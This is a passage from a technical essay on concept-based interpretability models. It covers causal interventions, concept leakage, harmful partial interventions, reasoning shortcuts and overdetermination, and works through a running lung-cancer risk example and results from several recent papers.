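P(Ŷ_w′ | x) = Σₜ P(Ŷ | w′, t∖W) × P(t | x).

Here x is the photograph, Ŷ the prediction, W the changed features and w′ their new values, and t runs over the combinations of features that the predictor uses. The part of each combination that the question does not change is t∖W. This is an ordinary concept intervention, averaged over any uncertainty about the features. Overwriting W gives the right counterfactual here because the other features would not have changed.

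To satisfy the rule for smoking, the hospital would have to remove L from the label predictor. Suppose it trains a new predictor on smoking and age alone, and the new predictor learns the average output of the old one. For patients under sixty, that average is 0.64 for smokers and 0.18 for non-smokers. The patient now receives 0.64 and would have received 0.18 if she had not smoked. Both columns in the table of types give this answer.

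The new predictor is much weaker. With a threshold of 0.5 for high risk, the old network classified patients under sixty according to their lungs, while the new one classifies every smoker as high risk and every non-smoker as low. If the old classifications were correct, the new ones are wrong for 24% of the smokers and 20% of the non-smokers. The new predictor gives one answer because it ignores the patient's lungs, and the doctor is as uncertain about them as before.

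Hwang and colleagues describe this as a fundamental trade-off between causal interpretability and accuracy, but their proof is about sets of features. It shows that the more features a predictor uses, the fewer questions have a single answer, so a user who wants to ask more questions must restrict the features the predictor uses. How much accuracy is lost depends on the data. Dropping a feature that adds nothing to the others doesn't reduce accuracy, and they note that when a predictor is based on smile and gender, questions about either one have a single answer. At the other extreme, a predictor that always outputs the same number satisfies the rule for every question.

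### Bars, digits and celebrities

To test the rule, Hwang and colleagues needed data for which they knew the true counterfactuals, so they generated BarMNIST, a dataset of 60,000 pictures of coloured digits, some with a bar at the top. Whether the digit is low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9) influences whether the bar appears. Colour is correlated with the digit but does not influence the other features. The label depends on all three features, and a random 10% of labels are flipped.

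They trained four models that differed in which features the predictor used. The table lists them from most to least accurate and shows the result of applying the rule to two questions.

| Features used | What if the digit were different? | What if the colour were different? |
|---|---|---|
| Bar, digit, colour | no single answer | single answer |
| Bar, digit | no single answer | single answer |
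| Digit, colour | single answer | single answer |
| Digit | single answer | single answer |

The estimates matched the rule's predictions. All four models gave correct estimates for changes to the colour. For changes to the digit, the two models without the bar were correct, while the most accurate model had a large error. A model that uses the digit and colour is therefore the best choice for questions about the digit. Another test used a different causal graph, in which the bar influenced the colour, and the task was to predict the digit. A predictor that used only the bar correctly estimated the effect of changing the bar, while one that also used the colour was far off.

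The celebrity photographs are less informative, because nobody knows what these people would have looked like with a different expression. Hwang and colleagues assumed that smiling affects the cheekbones and whether the mouth is open. They built one predictor of attractiveness from smile and gender alone, and adding a smile consistently raised its score. In predictors that also used the cheekbones, or the cheekbones and the mouth, adding a smile often did not raise the score.

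Hwang and colleagues cite their model's agreement with human judgement as a point in its favour. But a network may respond to smiles differently from people, and a correct answer about it would then go against common sense. The stronger response could also come from leaving features out. In the lung example, removing smoking lowers the old network's output by 0.09 when the lungs stay fixed, but lowers the new predictor's output by 0.46, because smoking is now a proxy for the lungs. A smile may be a proxy for cheekbones in the same way.

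### What remains open when the weights are known

Hwang and colleagues conclude that concept-based models are not causally interpretable in general. On their conference slides, they go further and write that existing models "cannot answer their own counterfactual questions".

The cheekbone example does not support the stronger wording. Both of its models contain the same classifier, which labels a face attractive if there is a smile or high cheekbones. The models differ only in how a man's cheekbones respond when he stops smiling, which is a fact about faces. In both models, the classifier returns "attractive" if a user sets the smile concept to absent and keeps the high cheekbones, and "not attractive" if she sets both to absent. A classifier with known weights always gives a determinate output for given concept values. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) likewise treats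 an intervention as well defined on any given causal model, with questions of identifiability arising when the model is not fully specified.

The same holds for networks with links between their concepts. A lung network with the equation L = (S and U₁) or U₂ built in would return 0.23, and one built on the other column of the table of types would return 0.05. The patient files can't show which network is right about the patient, so linking the concepts picks one value from the range but doesn't narrow the range.

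The result of Hwang and colleagues seriously limits claims about the whole model. We do not have the file that this woman would have had as a non-smoker, and its contents depend on what would have happened to her lungs.

Removing L from the predictor may not be enough to avoid this. The theorem assumes that the predictor receives the true features, but a real predictor receives the encoder's estimates, and Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that errors in these estimates carry over into the answer. Suppose again that the encoder outputs "smoker" for every scan that shows damage. If the woman had never smoked but her lungs were damaged anyway, the new predictor would still have returned 0.64. The expected output can therefore be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.30, depending on the mechanism, even though L is no longer among the concepts. A concept bottleneck model is still a function of its input, so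 the result about pixel-based networks applies to it except to the extent that its encoder recovers the true concepts.

The claim that concept models are not causally interpretable in general is therefore correct for questions about what would have happened if a person had been different, whenever the predictor uses something that the change would have affected. It doesn't apply to questions about the label predictor. Where it does apply, a range of possible answers can still be useful. If there is no common cause and the encoder extracts the concepts correctly from this patient's file, there is a probability of at least 0.74 that the original network would have put her below 0.5 had she not smoked. Her doctor can't give her an exact probability, but can tell her that smoking probably made the difference to the network's classification.

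## What if a concept carries more information than its name says?

In the lung example so far, the "smoker" unit outputs exactly 1 for smokers and 0 for everyone else. Trained encoders usually output a value in between, such as a probability, and the exact value can depend on things other than smoking. *Leakage* is information in a concept's representation beyond the concept it is named for.

### A second signal in the smoker unit

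Suppose the hospital retrains the lung network with probabilities as concept values. Asbestos exposure is not one of the concepts, but it raises the risk and leaves traces in the scans. The new encoder outputs 0.90 for smokers who never worked with asbestos and 0.99 for smokers who did. The new label predictor computes the same sum as before, but adds 2 whenever the smoker unit is above 0.95.

Checking the concept values won't reveal the problem, because 0.90 and 0.99 both mean "smoker", but it appears when a user changes them. One low-risk smoker has damaged lungs and is under sixty. Her sum is −3 + 0.45 + 4 = 1.45, which gives a risk of 0.81. Her doctor knows that she smokes and sets the unit to 1, which raises the sum to 3.5 and the risk to 0.97. The doctor only meant to confirm that the patient smokes, but 1 is also in the range that the label predictor treats as asbestos exposure.

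A high-risk smoker who is otherwise the same starts with a risk of 0.97. Setting her smoker unit to 0 lowers the risk to 0.73, a drop of 0.24. But this also removes the asbestos signal. If the label predictor had kept the extra 2, the sum would have been 3 and the risk 0.95, so smoking itself accounts for a drop of only 0.02. The unit's effect on the output is 0.24, but the doctor would be wrong to call that the effect of smoking.

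### Two kinds of leakage

A concept can legitimately carry information about other things. Smokers have damaged lungs more often than non-smokers, so even a perfect smoker unit carries information about lung damage. A definition of leakage therefore has to compare the unit with the true concept.

The comparison uses *mutual information*, written I(A; B), which is the average amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. It is zero if the two are independent. Let Cᵢ be the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ its representation in the network and Y the label. Espinosa Zarlenga describes two forms of leakage:

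- inter-concept leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ), where j is another concept;
- task leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y).

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the first form with cancer. A tumour's grade describes how aggressive it looks under a microscope, and its stage describes how far the cancer has spread. The two are correlated, so a network's value for "grade" may also contain information about stage. Doctors define and assess them separately, and a value that mixes them could mislead doctors when they choose a treatment.

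The smoker unit is a case of task leakage. Suppose that 50 of 100 patients smoke, and that 25 of the smokers and none of the non-smokers are at high risk. The uncertainty about who is at high risk is 0.81 bits. Knowing who smokes removes 0.31 bits of that uncertainty. The leaky unit removes all 0.81 bits, an excess of 0.50, because a value of 0.99 always means high risk and any other value means low risk.

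### How the extra information gets in

Espinosa Zarlenga reports that Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that soft values, such as probabilities and logits, let a label predictor use information about other concepts or about the label. Havasi and colleagues responded in 2022 with *hard* concept bottleneck models, in which the label predictor receives only concept predictions rounded to 0 or 1, which leave little room for additional information.

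Joint training encourages the encoder to put extra information into soft concept values when this improves the label prediction. With cross-entropy, the usual measure of error for yes-or-no concepts, outputting 0.90 instead of 0.99 for a smoker adds 0.095 to the concept error. Joint training multiplies this increase by λ, the weight on the concept error. At the 0.01 that Koh and colleagues chose for the birds, the weighted increase is about 0.001, so even a tiny reduction in the label error outweighs it. Parisini and colleagues found that leakage decreased as λ increased but never reached zero, and at values above about 10 the networks often failed to learn the label properly. Sequential training removes the incentive because it trains the encoder without the label. The encoder's probabilities can still vary with other features of the scan, though, and the label predictor can learn to use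 that variation.

Pressure to leak is greatest when the concepts omit information that helps predict the label. A set of concepts is *complete* for a label if the input adds little or no information about the label once the concepts are known, or I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0, where Y is the label, X is the input and C is the full list of concepts. The lung network's concepts are incomplete because they omit asbestos. Parisini and colleagues removed about a third of the concepts from three synthetic datasets and trained networks at three levels of λ. Leakage increased in eight of the nine comparisons.

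Leakage can also make up for a label predictor that is too simple. Parisini and colleagues labeled pictures of three-dimensional shapes by combinations of concepts that a single linear layer cannot represent. A linear predictor reached 85.4% accuracy with hard concept values and 99.8% with soft ones. The concepts were complete, so the encoder had presumably computed part of the label itself and passed the result on in the soft values.

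Hybrid models deliberately include unlabelled units as a side channel. Espinosa Zarlenga counts this as leakage too, because these units can carry information about the label and any concept.

Concept embedding models use their vectors in place of a separate channel. Both vectors for "smoker" come from the patient's file, so either can contain information about asbestos exposure, and that information may remain when a user sets smoking to absent. This would help in the example, because only smoking would change. But the "non-smoker" vector can also encode that the patient smokes, and then the output will change too little.

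Parisini and colleagues found that such vectors for a yes-or-no concept were divided by the final label as well as by the concept, at every training setting. If the vectors carried only the concept, they would form two uniform clusters. Stronger concept supervision reduced leakage in the concept probabilities but increased the information about other concepts in the vectors. Parisini and colleagues conclude that embedding models are not interpretable.

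Their evidence is stronger for inter-concept leakage than for task leakage. Estimates of mutual information depend on how many numbers a representation contains, so they could not subtract the estimate for a true concept from the estimate for a vector. But the true concepts in their data were almost independent of one another, so nearly all the information a vector contained about another concept was leakage.

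### Predicting the response from a score

For concepts with a single number, Parisini and colleagues turn the definitions into scores. The *concepts-task leakage score* of concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, (I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)) ÷ H(y)),

where H(y) is the total uncertainty about the label. For the smoker unit it is 0.50 ÷ 0.81 = 0.62. The *interconcept leakage score* compares how much two units say about each other with how much the two true concepts do. In both cases the score for the whole network is an average over its concepts.

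To check whether the scores are useful, they compared them with the accuracy a network loses when it receives true concept values. This loss is the accuracy of a label predictor trained on true concepts minus the accuracy of the network's own label predictor when given the same true concepts.

Two networks for the three-dimensional shapes show how large this loss can be. Both predicted essentially every concept and label correctly, and they differed only in λ. Setting all concepts to their true values did not reduce the accuracy of the network with λ = 0.1, but it reduced that of the network with λ = 0.01 by 67 percentage points. The concepts were already correct when rounded, so this change only replaced values between 0 and 1 with exactly 0 or 1, as when the doctor changed 0.90 to 1.

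Over six synthetic datasets, with 60 or 70 networks each, the correlation between this loss and the concepts-task score ranged from 0.54 to 0.84. The range was 0.48 to 0.86 for the interconcept score and 0.27 to 0.82 for an older measure. Parisini and colleagues call the first correlation significant in all six datasets, although in one the p-value was 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The scores can help a designer choose between networks, but correlations of this size are too weak for a doctor to use the scores to estimate the error in a single patient's answer.

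A network that loses no accuracy in the test may still leak, because the test uses only true values. A label predictor can be accurate on those even if it also relies on a hidden signal.

### Making the bottleneck real

Ordinary training would accept a unit that contained the entire input, as long as it also predicted its concept. The remedy that Almudévar and colleagues propose, the *minimal concept bottleneck model*, adds a penalty on

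I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ),

the information that unit Zⱼ still contains about the input X when the true concept Cⱼ is known. If this is zero, all smokers look the same to the label predictor, apart from random noise.

For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls the unit towards 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. In the lung example, the probabilities 0.90 and 0.99 correspond to logits of 2.2 and 4.6, and both would move towards 3. Training also adds random noise to the units, which makes small differences between patients unreliable as signals. Setting "smoker" to present then sets the unit to around 3, which is where it sits for all smokers after training.

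Almudévar and colleagues tested this by leaving some image properties off the concept list. They then measured how much of the uncertainty about these properties the units removed beyond what the true concepts did. The table shows the results for properties they treated as relevant to the label, with the penalty at its strictest setting.

| Dataset | Leakage, standard bottleneck | Leakage, concept embeddings | Leakage, minimal model | Label accuracy, standard | Label accuracy, minimal |
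|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (object shape) | 28.1% | 43.2% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (object shape) | 18.1% | 15.8% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday photographs) | 18.5% | 27.2% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 3.9% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals | 1.4% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

In the first two datasets, the named concepts carry little information about the object's shape, yet the standard bottleneck recognised it almost every time. Its accuracy must have come from other information, and accuracy collapsed when the penalty removed that information. The penalty removed much less of this leakage on the photographs. Almost all of it remained in CIFAR-10, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing it completely is difficult for varied images.

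Standard bottlenecks also kept information that is useless for the label. On Shapes3D, their units removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about the object's orientation, while the minimal model's units removed none.

Extra information in a unit affects the output only if the label predictor receives it. On MPI3D, an autoregressive model introduced by Havasi and colleagues leaked as much as the standard bottleneck by this measure (28.2%). But its label predictor received only rounded values, and its accuracy was 24.2%.

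Almudévar and colleagues argue that their model's lower accuracy is not a failure, because its predictions rely less on unnamed information. This supports the causal reading. If each unit contains only information about its named concept, changing "smoker" changes only what the label predictor receives about smoking. However, the network is often wrong when the concepts are incomplete.

### Inputs unlike the training data

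An expert's corrections would be especially useful when the input is poor, such as a blurred scan that a doctor can still read. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) added noise to bird photographs and corrected the concepts. With all concepts corrected, a standard bottleneck was as accurate on noisy photographs as on clean ones, but a concept embedding model was much less accurate on the noisy ones.

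Once a user has set every concept in a standard bottleneck, the label predictor's input no longer depends on the noisy photograph, but an embedding model still computes its concept vectors from that photograph. Hidden information in those vectors that helped on clean inputs can now mislead the label predictor. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this *leakage poisoning*.

They propose a minimum standard for any kind of input. After a correction, the network should be at least as accurate as the best possible classifier that knows only the corrected concepts. Their own design, MixCEM, gives each concept a pair of fixed vectors, which are the same for every input, and adds a part computed from the input. It multiplies the added part by

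1 − H(p),

where p is the predicted probability of the concept and H(p) is its uncertainty in bits. At p = 0.99 the factor is 0.92, at p = 0.9 it is 0.53, and at p = 0.5 it is zero. The encoder was less certain about concepts in noisy photographs, so the factor reduces leakage where it is likely to do harm. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that MixCEM responds better to corrections than strong competitors on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

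This protection depends on the encoder being uncertain. If the encoder is confidently wrong about an unusual scan, the hidden signal still gets through. The design protects accuracy after a concept is corrected, and it is meant to let extra information through on familiar inputs. A user who changes a concept on a familiar input still has to consider what else the vectors contain.

### The case for keeping some leakage

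Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake, because concept lists are nearly always incomplete in practice. On the bird data with 22 of the 112 attributes, an independently trained bottleneck identified the species correctly 47.6% of the time. A hybrid model with 500 unlabelled units did so 73.3% of the time, and it recognised the named concepts about as well as the bottleneck did.

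He calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. Each concept's representation has to split into a part that interventions change and a residual part R. *Sufficiency* requires the residual to supply whatever the concepts lack:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C).

*Localisation* requires a concept's contribution to the label prediction to lie in the part that interventions change. In the lung network, this would mean recording asbestos in a separate unit and using the smoker unit only for smoking. Setting "smoker" to 0 for the high-risk patient would then lower the risk from 0.97 to 0.95, which is the correct effect of smoking on the label predictor's output. This kind of leakage would be compatible with a causal reading of the label predictor, but the named concepts would still be only part of the explanation.

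To encourage such an arrangement, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss, L_int, which is the error on the label when all named concepts have their true values. Several leaky models that had hardly responded to corrections became responsive, and so did even an ordinary network with no training on concept labels. During that network's training, he replaced the values of 22 neurons with the true values of the 22 concepts, and the neurons came to track those concepts on their own, with an average AUROC of 0.81. He hypothesizes that networks do this because it is the simplest solution.

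Most of his evidence concerns accuracy after correction. One test, which is closer to the causal reading, compares the five largest weights for each species in the hybrid model with those in a leak-free one. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, nearly as many as between two leak-free models trained from different random starting points (4.45). Without L_int, only 2.01 were the same. So the training preserved the role of the most important concepts. But 500 smaller weights can together have a large influence, and a weight's size is hard to interpret without knowing how much its unit varies. The test does not measure how much of a prediction comes from the unnamed units.

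Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that with incomplete concepts, even a leak-free model can't fully explain its predictions. That is true if the explanation has to account for a patient's true risk, which smoking, lung damage and age don't fully determine. But those three concepts do determine the output of a leak-free lung network, so they fully explain why it gave that output, whereas they only partly explain the output of a leaky one.

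He replies that partial explanations are useful, and that few people would give up so much accuracy to get complete ones. Parisini and colleagues instead consider a task unsuitable for a concept-based approach if the concepts are incomplete and no further labels are available.

### Corrections that make the prediction worse

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo et al., October 2026) proves that the two conditions for benign leakage do not guarantee that corrections help. The proof constructs cases in which localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes, yet correcting the concept increases the label error by an arbitrarily large amount.

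In the lung network, correcting a concept can make the prediction worse. Suppose the encoder misses lung damage on blurred scans, and a side channel compensates by adding 4 to the sum. A non-smoker under sixty has damaged lungs and a blurred scan. Her L is 0, but the side channel brings the sum to 1 and the risk to 0.73, which is correct. Her doctor notices that L is wrong and sets it to 1. The side channel still adds 4, so the damage counts twice and the risk rises to 0.99. The network also gives the wrong answer if the doctor asks what the risk would be with healthy lungs. L is already 0, so setting it to 0 changes nothing, and the risk stays at 0.73 because the side channel still counts the damage.

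The theorem shows that harmful cases exist, but finding out how common they are takes experiments. Verghese and colleagues drew 80 different sets of 50 attributes from the bird data and trained hybrid models on each. They corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders, and counted an order as harmful if the average error rose above its starting value at any point.

Training with L_int did what it was meant to do, since the average error was lower after all 50 corrections than before. But 91.2% of the orders were harmful somewhere along the way. This matters because people rarely check 50 concepts. Verghese and colleagues therefore add a second term, L_mono, which penalises any single correction that increases the error:

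max(0, error after the correction − error before it).

With both terms, 51.4% of the orders were harmful. The worst increase along an order fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004 on average, while label accuracy hardly changed (78.2% and 78.1%). An order counts as harmful however small the increase, so the 51.4% makes the remaining harm look more serious than the 0.0004 does. Both figures are based on averages over many photographs, and an individual prediction can get much worse. Harm was greater when the chosen attributes left more of the label unexplained.

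L_mono protects accuracy at every step of a correction. In training, both terms only replace the encoder's values with true ones, so neither rewards the right response to the false values in a "what if" question.

### Should the hidden signal change too?

The hybrid models above don't update the unlabelled units when a user changes a concept. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) propose updating these units too. Their model extends the stochastic bottleneck, which uses correlations between concepts to update the others when a user changes one. It also estimates how each unlabelled unit varies with the named concepts, and uses that estimate to update the unit when a user sets a concept.

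The model reached 91.8% accuracy on photographs of animals when it used only 9 of the 85 attributes, compared with 68.4% for a stochastic bottleneck without the extra units. On the birds, with 22 attributes, the accuracies were 68.2% and 49.0%. Correcting every concept there raised the new model's accuracy above 90%.

The bird data also suggest that leakage helps by making up for the encoder's mistakes as well as for missing concepts. A linear classifier given the true values of the same 22 attributes reached 84.9%, far above the 49.0%, so much of the gap comes from those mistakes. Double counting can arise when unlabelled units compensate for them.

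If the side channel is large, the model can rely on it instead of the concepts to make predictions. When Marcou and colleagues increased the number of unlabelled units from 20 to 500 and trained without L_int, correcting concepts barely changed accuracy, even though the encoder recognised the concepts about as well as before. With L_int, correcting concepts had a strong effect at either size.

These results again concern accuracy after correction. For that purpose, it makes sense to update unlabelled units by correlation, as with named concepts. If smokers were more likely to have worked with asbestos, correcting a record that wrongly lists a patient as a smoker should also lower the value of an unlabelled unit that tracks asbestos.

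The same update gives the wrong answer when the doctor asks what the output would have been if a smoker had never smoked. The smoker's work history would be the same, so the asbestos signal should stay. A fixed side channel gives the right answer here, but not if the hidden signal is something smoking causes, such as a chronic cough. That signal would have to change to capture the total effect of smoking.

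So neither rule is right for every hidden signal, and choosing between them requires knowing what each unlabelled unit represents. Marcou and colleagues suggest that the pattern of correlations could help, but leave this to later work. Hwang and colleagues' rule for questions with a single answer has the same problem, because it allows the label predictor to use only features that the changed concept does not influence, and nobody can check whether the concept influences an unlabelled unit.

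## What else can make a correctly run test mislead?

A network with no leakage can still mislead the doctor. Its "smoker" unit may detect something other than smoking, or she may enter a combination of concepts that the label predictor never received in training. When she changes one concept, another may keep the output the same. The weight on smoking may also reflect something many smokers share, such as working with asbestos, rather than an effect of smoking.

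### A unit that detects something else

The encoder that outputs "smoker" for every damaged scan has such a unit. If every smoker in the data has damaged lungs and nobody else does, the encoder's output is correct for every patient. Leakage scores don't reveal the problem, because in these data the two concepts contain the same information. If the doctor sets the smoker unit to 0 and the predicted risk falls, she has learned how the label predictor uses a second indicator of lung damage.

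In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues looked for such units in bottleneck models trained on the bird photographs, using saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a unit's value. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the map for "leg color" missed the legs, although the networks predicted both concepts correctly. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) describes a network that predicts whether a sparrow's bill is shorter than its head without needing to see the bill.

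The labels may make a test misleading, since Koh and colleagues gave every photograph the majority attributes of its species. An encoder trained on these labels can recognise a crow by its head and output "black legs", which counts as correct even if the legs are hidden. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) therefore warns against concluding that bottleneck models can't learn meaningful concepts before testing them on data labelled image by image. Saliency maps are also weak evidence, and Margeloiu and colleagues themselves suspect that existing saliency methods may not suit these models.

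Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, changed the pixels instead. They define a concept's *local region* as the smallest part of the input that determines the concept. A unit respects *locality* if changes outside this region leave its value alone. They measure this in three ways:

- The adversarial score is the largest change in the unit that any distortion outside the region can cause. (They call it "locality leakage", but it does not measure leakage in the sense of extra information.)
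- The intervention score compares an image with other images in the dataset that have the same value for the concept, and takes the largest difference in the unit.
- The masking scores give the average change in the unit when a patch covers the concept's own region, and when it covers the region of an unrelated concept.

A unit that respects locality should react strongly to a patch over its own region and hardly at all to one elsewhere.

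| Images | Model | Own region covered | Unrelated region covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangles and squares | Standard bottleneck | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Triangles and squares | Concept embeddings | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Birds | Standard bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds | Concept embeddings | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Everyday photographs | Standard bottleneck | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Everyday photographs | Concept embeddings | 0.024 | 0.020 |

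In the bird images, covering the tail affected the prediction of its colour about as much as covering another part did. Raman and colleagues conclude that the network predicts the tail's colour from the head or body. Using patches of average colour instead of black gave similar results.

The pictures of triangles and squares are a useful comparison because the shape at one position gives no information about the shapes at the others. On them, the standard bottleneck passes the masking test but fails the adversarial test with the worst possible score, 1.000. The adversarial score therefore shows only that distant pixels *can* change a unit's output, not that they do so in ordinary pictures. The masking scores are more informative for "what if" questions.

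Raman and colleagues recommend concept embeddings partly because these lowered the adversarial score to 0.724. But on the same pictures, covering the wrong shape moved the embedding model's units almost as much as covering the right one, which casts doubt on that recommendation.

More varied training data is a better-supported remedy. When the training images included half of the available concept combinations, the intervention score fell to 0.06 on the shapes and 0.14 on the birds and everyday photographs. In the lung example, the hospital would need data from smokers with healthy lungs and non-smokers with damaged ones. An encoder that ignores smoking would then make mistakes.

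### Right answers from swapped concepts

Some networks learn without concept labels, from only the final labels and perhaps a rule that connects concepts to those labels. A *reasoning shortcut* occurs when such a network reaches the right labels through concepts with the wrong meanings. For example, a driving network might confuse pedestrians with red lights, because the car has to stop for both. A user who sets "pedestrian" to absent could then be changing the network's concept of a red light instead.

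*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) gives an example with four units that should stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. Training requires only that the values of the units for 0 and 3 add up to 3, and that those for 1 and 2 do too. Even if every unit must have a different value, eight assignments satisfy both rules. Specifying which unit stands for 1 also fixes the unit for 2, but the values for 0 and 3 can still be swapped.

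A network can also merge concepts. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) discusses a task in which the training examples include 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6 but few other sums. A network that reads both 2 and 4 as 3, and reads 3 as 2, gets both sums right, because it computes 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) gives a simpler case, a network that reads every pair of digits adding up to 10 as 8 and 2.

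How much this matters depends on the final label. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) trained a bottleneck model on pairs of handwritten digits without concept labels. They measured its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. When the label was the sum of the digits, the model scored 0.98 on the labels and 0.99 on the digits. When the label was only whether the sum was odd or even, it scored 0.90 on the labels and 0.09 on the digits. A network can solve the odd-or-even task by recording only whether each digit is odd, so it doesn't need to identify the digits.

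Supplying the correct rule helped but did not solve the problem. A system with the odd-or-even rule built in scored 0.99 on the labels but 0.43 on the digits. With digits from 0 to 4, Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 shortcuts if the rule is fixed and about 100,000 if the network also has to learn it.

Training the same network several times can expose a shortcut. *Accelerating NeurASP with vectorization and caching* (2026) describes a task with playing cards in which the 3 of clubs and the 2 of spades both have the value 6. Accuracy on the final answer converged to the same level in all five runs, but accuracy on the cards varied widely. The network had swapped or merged different cards in each run.

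If the rules are explicit, Takemura and colleagues can check them before training. Their program searches for every assignment of meanings that satisfies the rules, and a second program adds constraints until only the intended one remains. This method doesn't apply to a bottleneck whose label predictor is learned. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) summarises another approach, which makes the network uncertain between concepts that the data can't distinguish, for instance by combining several networks trained to disagree. The user then at least gets a warning that "pedestrian" may mean "red light".

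Concept labels remain the most direct remedy, and they rule out the swaps in these examples. But the bird images had concept labels too, and the encoder still predicted the tail's colour from the rest of the bird.

### A combination that never occurred

Now suppose the encoder detects smoking correctly, but the training data contain no non-smokers with damaged lungs. The label predictor could have learned the earlier sum, −3 + 0.5S + 4L + A, or it could have learned −3 + 0.5S + 4SL + A, in which lung damage counts only for smokers. The two formulas compare as follows for patients under sixty.

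| Smoker | Damaged lungs | In the training data? | Risk, first formula | Risk, second formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | yes | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| no | yes | no | 0.73 | 0.05 |

Both formulas would fit any amount of such data equally well, but they give different answers when the doctor sets S to 0 and keeps L at 1. A second network trained on the same files might therefore give her the opposite answer.

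The effect can be large. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a bottleneck on the odd-or-even task with every pair of digits except those in which an even digit comes before an odd one. A label predictor can solve the training pairs by subtracting the second digit's parity from the first's. Odd minus even gives 1, and two digits of the same parity give 0. On the missing pairs, subtraction gives −1, a value that never came up in training. Even with full concept labels, the model's label score fell from 0.97 on the kinds of pair it was trained on to 0.40 on the missing kind.

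Also training the label predictor directly on true digits brought the second score back to 0.97. But a user who intervenes would enter the exact digits, so testing the predictor on exact digits is more relevant to interventions. In that test, it scored only 0.69 on the missing pairs, with wide variation between runs.

A simpler predictor can reduce the ambiguity. A linear one can't represent the product SL, so the same training data would lead to the first formula and to 0.73. That number depends on the assumption that the effects of smoking and lung damage add up. Theoretical work on extrapolation relies on similar assumptions. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) reviews results in which additive structure lets a model predict combinations it has never received. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) proves that data on one factor at a time can be enough to predict combinations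 of factors, but only within a restricted class of models.

Some new combinations are both absent from the data and impossible in reality. Crown colours, like the sizes in the crow example, each have their own yes-or-no unit. To change a plain black crown to white, a user therefore has to set white to 1 and all the other colours to 0.

The user therefore has to name an alternative. "What if the crown weren't black?" is incomplete, because switching off black alone leaves a bird with no crown colour. She can try each remaining colour and report the range of outputs. She also has to know which values exclude each other. A bird can't be both medium-sized and large, but its crown can be both black and white, like the striped crown of the white-crowned sparrow.

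Changing a group of concepts together prevents contradictions within the group but not unusual combinations across groups, such as a crow with a white crown. Verghese and colleagues point out that changing one concept without those that normally accompany it can produce such a combination even when the concept list is complete. They suggest that their training term for single corrections helps by exposing the label predictor to many mixtures of right and wrong values, but a crow with a white crown has no species label to train on.

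Before relying on an answer, the user can count how many training examples have the combination she is about to enter. If there are none, she can train several label predictors and compare their outputs to get some idea of how much of the answer is guesswork, although the outputs may agree even when they are guesswork.

### When either concept is enough

Suppose the hospital replaces the risk score with an alarm that goes off if the patient smokes or has damaged lungs. For a smoker with damaged lungs, changing either concept alone leaves the alarm on, so we would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

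| Smoker | Damaged lungs | Over sixty | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | on |
| no | yes | no | on |
| yes | no | no | on |
| yes | yes | yes | on |
| no | no | no | off |

Changing one concept at a time makes smoking and lung damage look as irrelevant as age, which the alarm ignores. Either smoking or lung damage is enough to set off the alarm, so changing one leaves the other to trigger it. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*. The single-change test shows whether a concept was necessary given everything else, and neither of these two was necessary.

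The same thing can happen less visibly in a network with a sigmoid. With the sum −3 + 5S + 5L, the patient's risk is 0.999. Removing either concept alone lowers the risk by 0.12, to 0.88, while removing both lowers it by 0.95, to 0.05.

This could easily happen with the bird data, because many attributes carry the same information. In *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, Bahadori and Heckerman (2020) set the least informative of 312 attributes to zero and retrained the label predictor. It still had what they call decent accuracy with 95% of the attributes set to zero. Because they retrained the predictor each time, the result shows that the attributes are redundant, but doesn't show that the original predictor relied on several at once.

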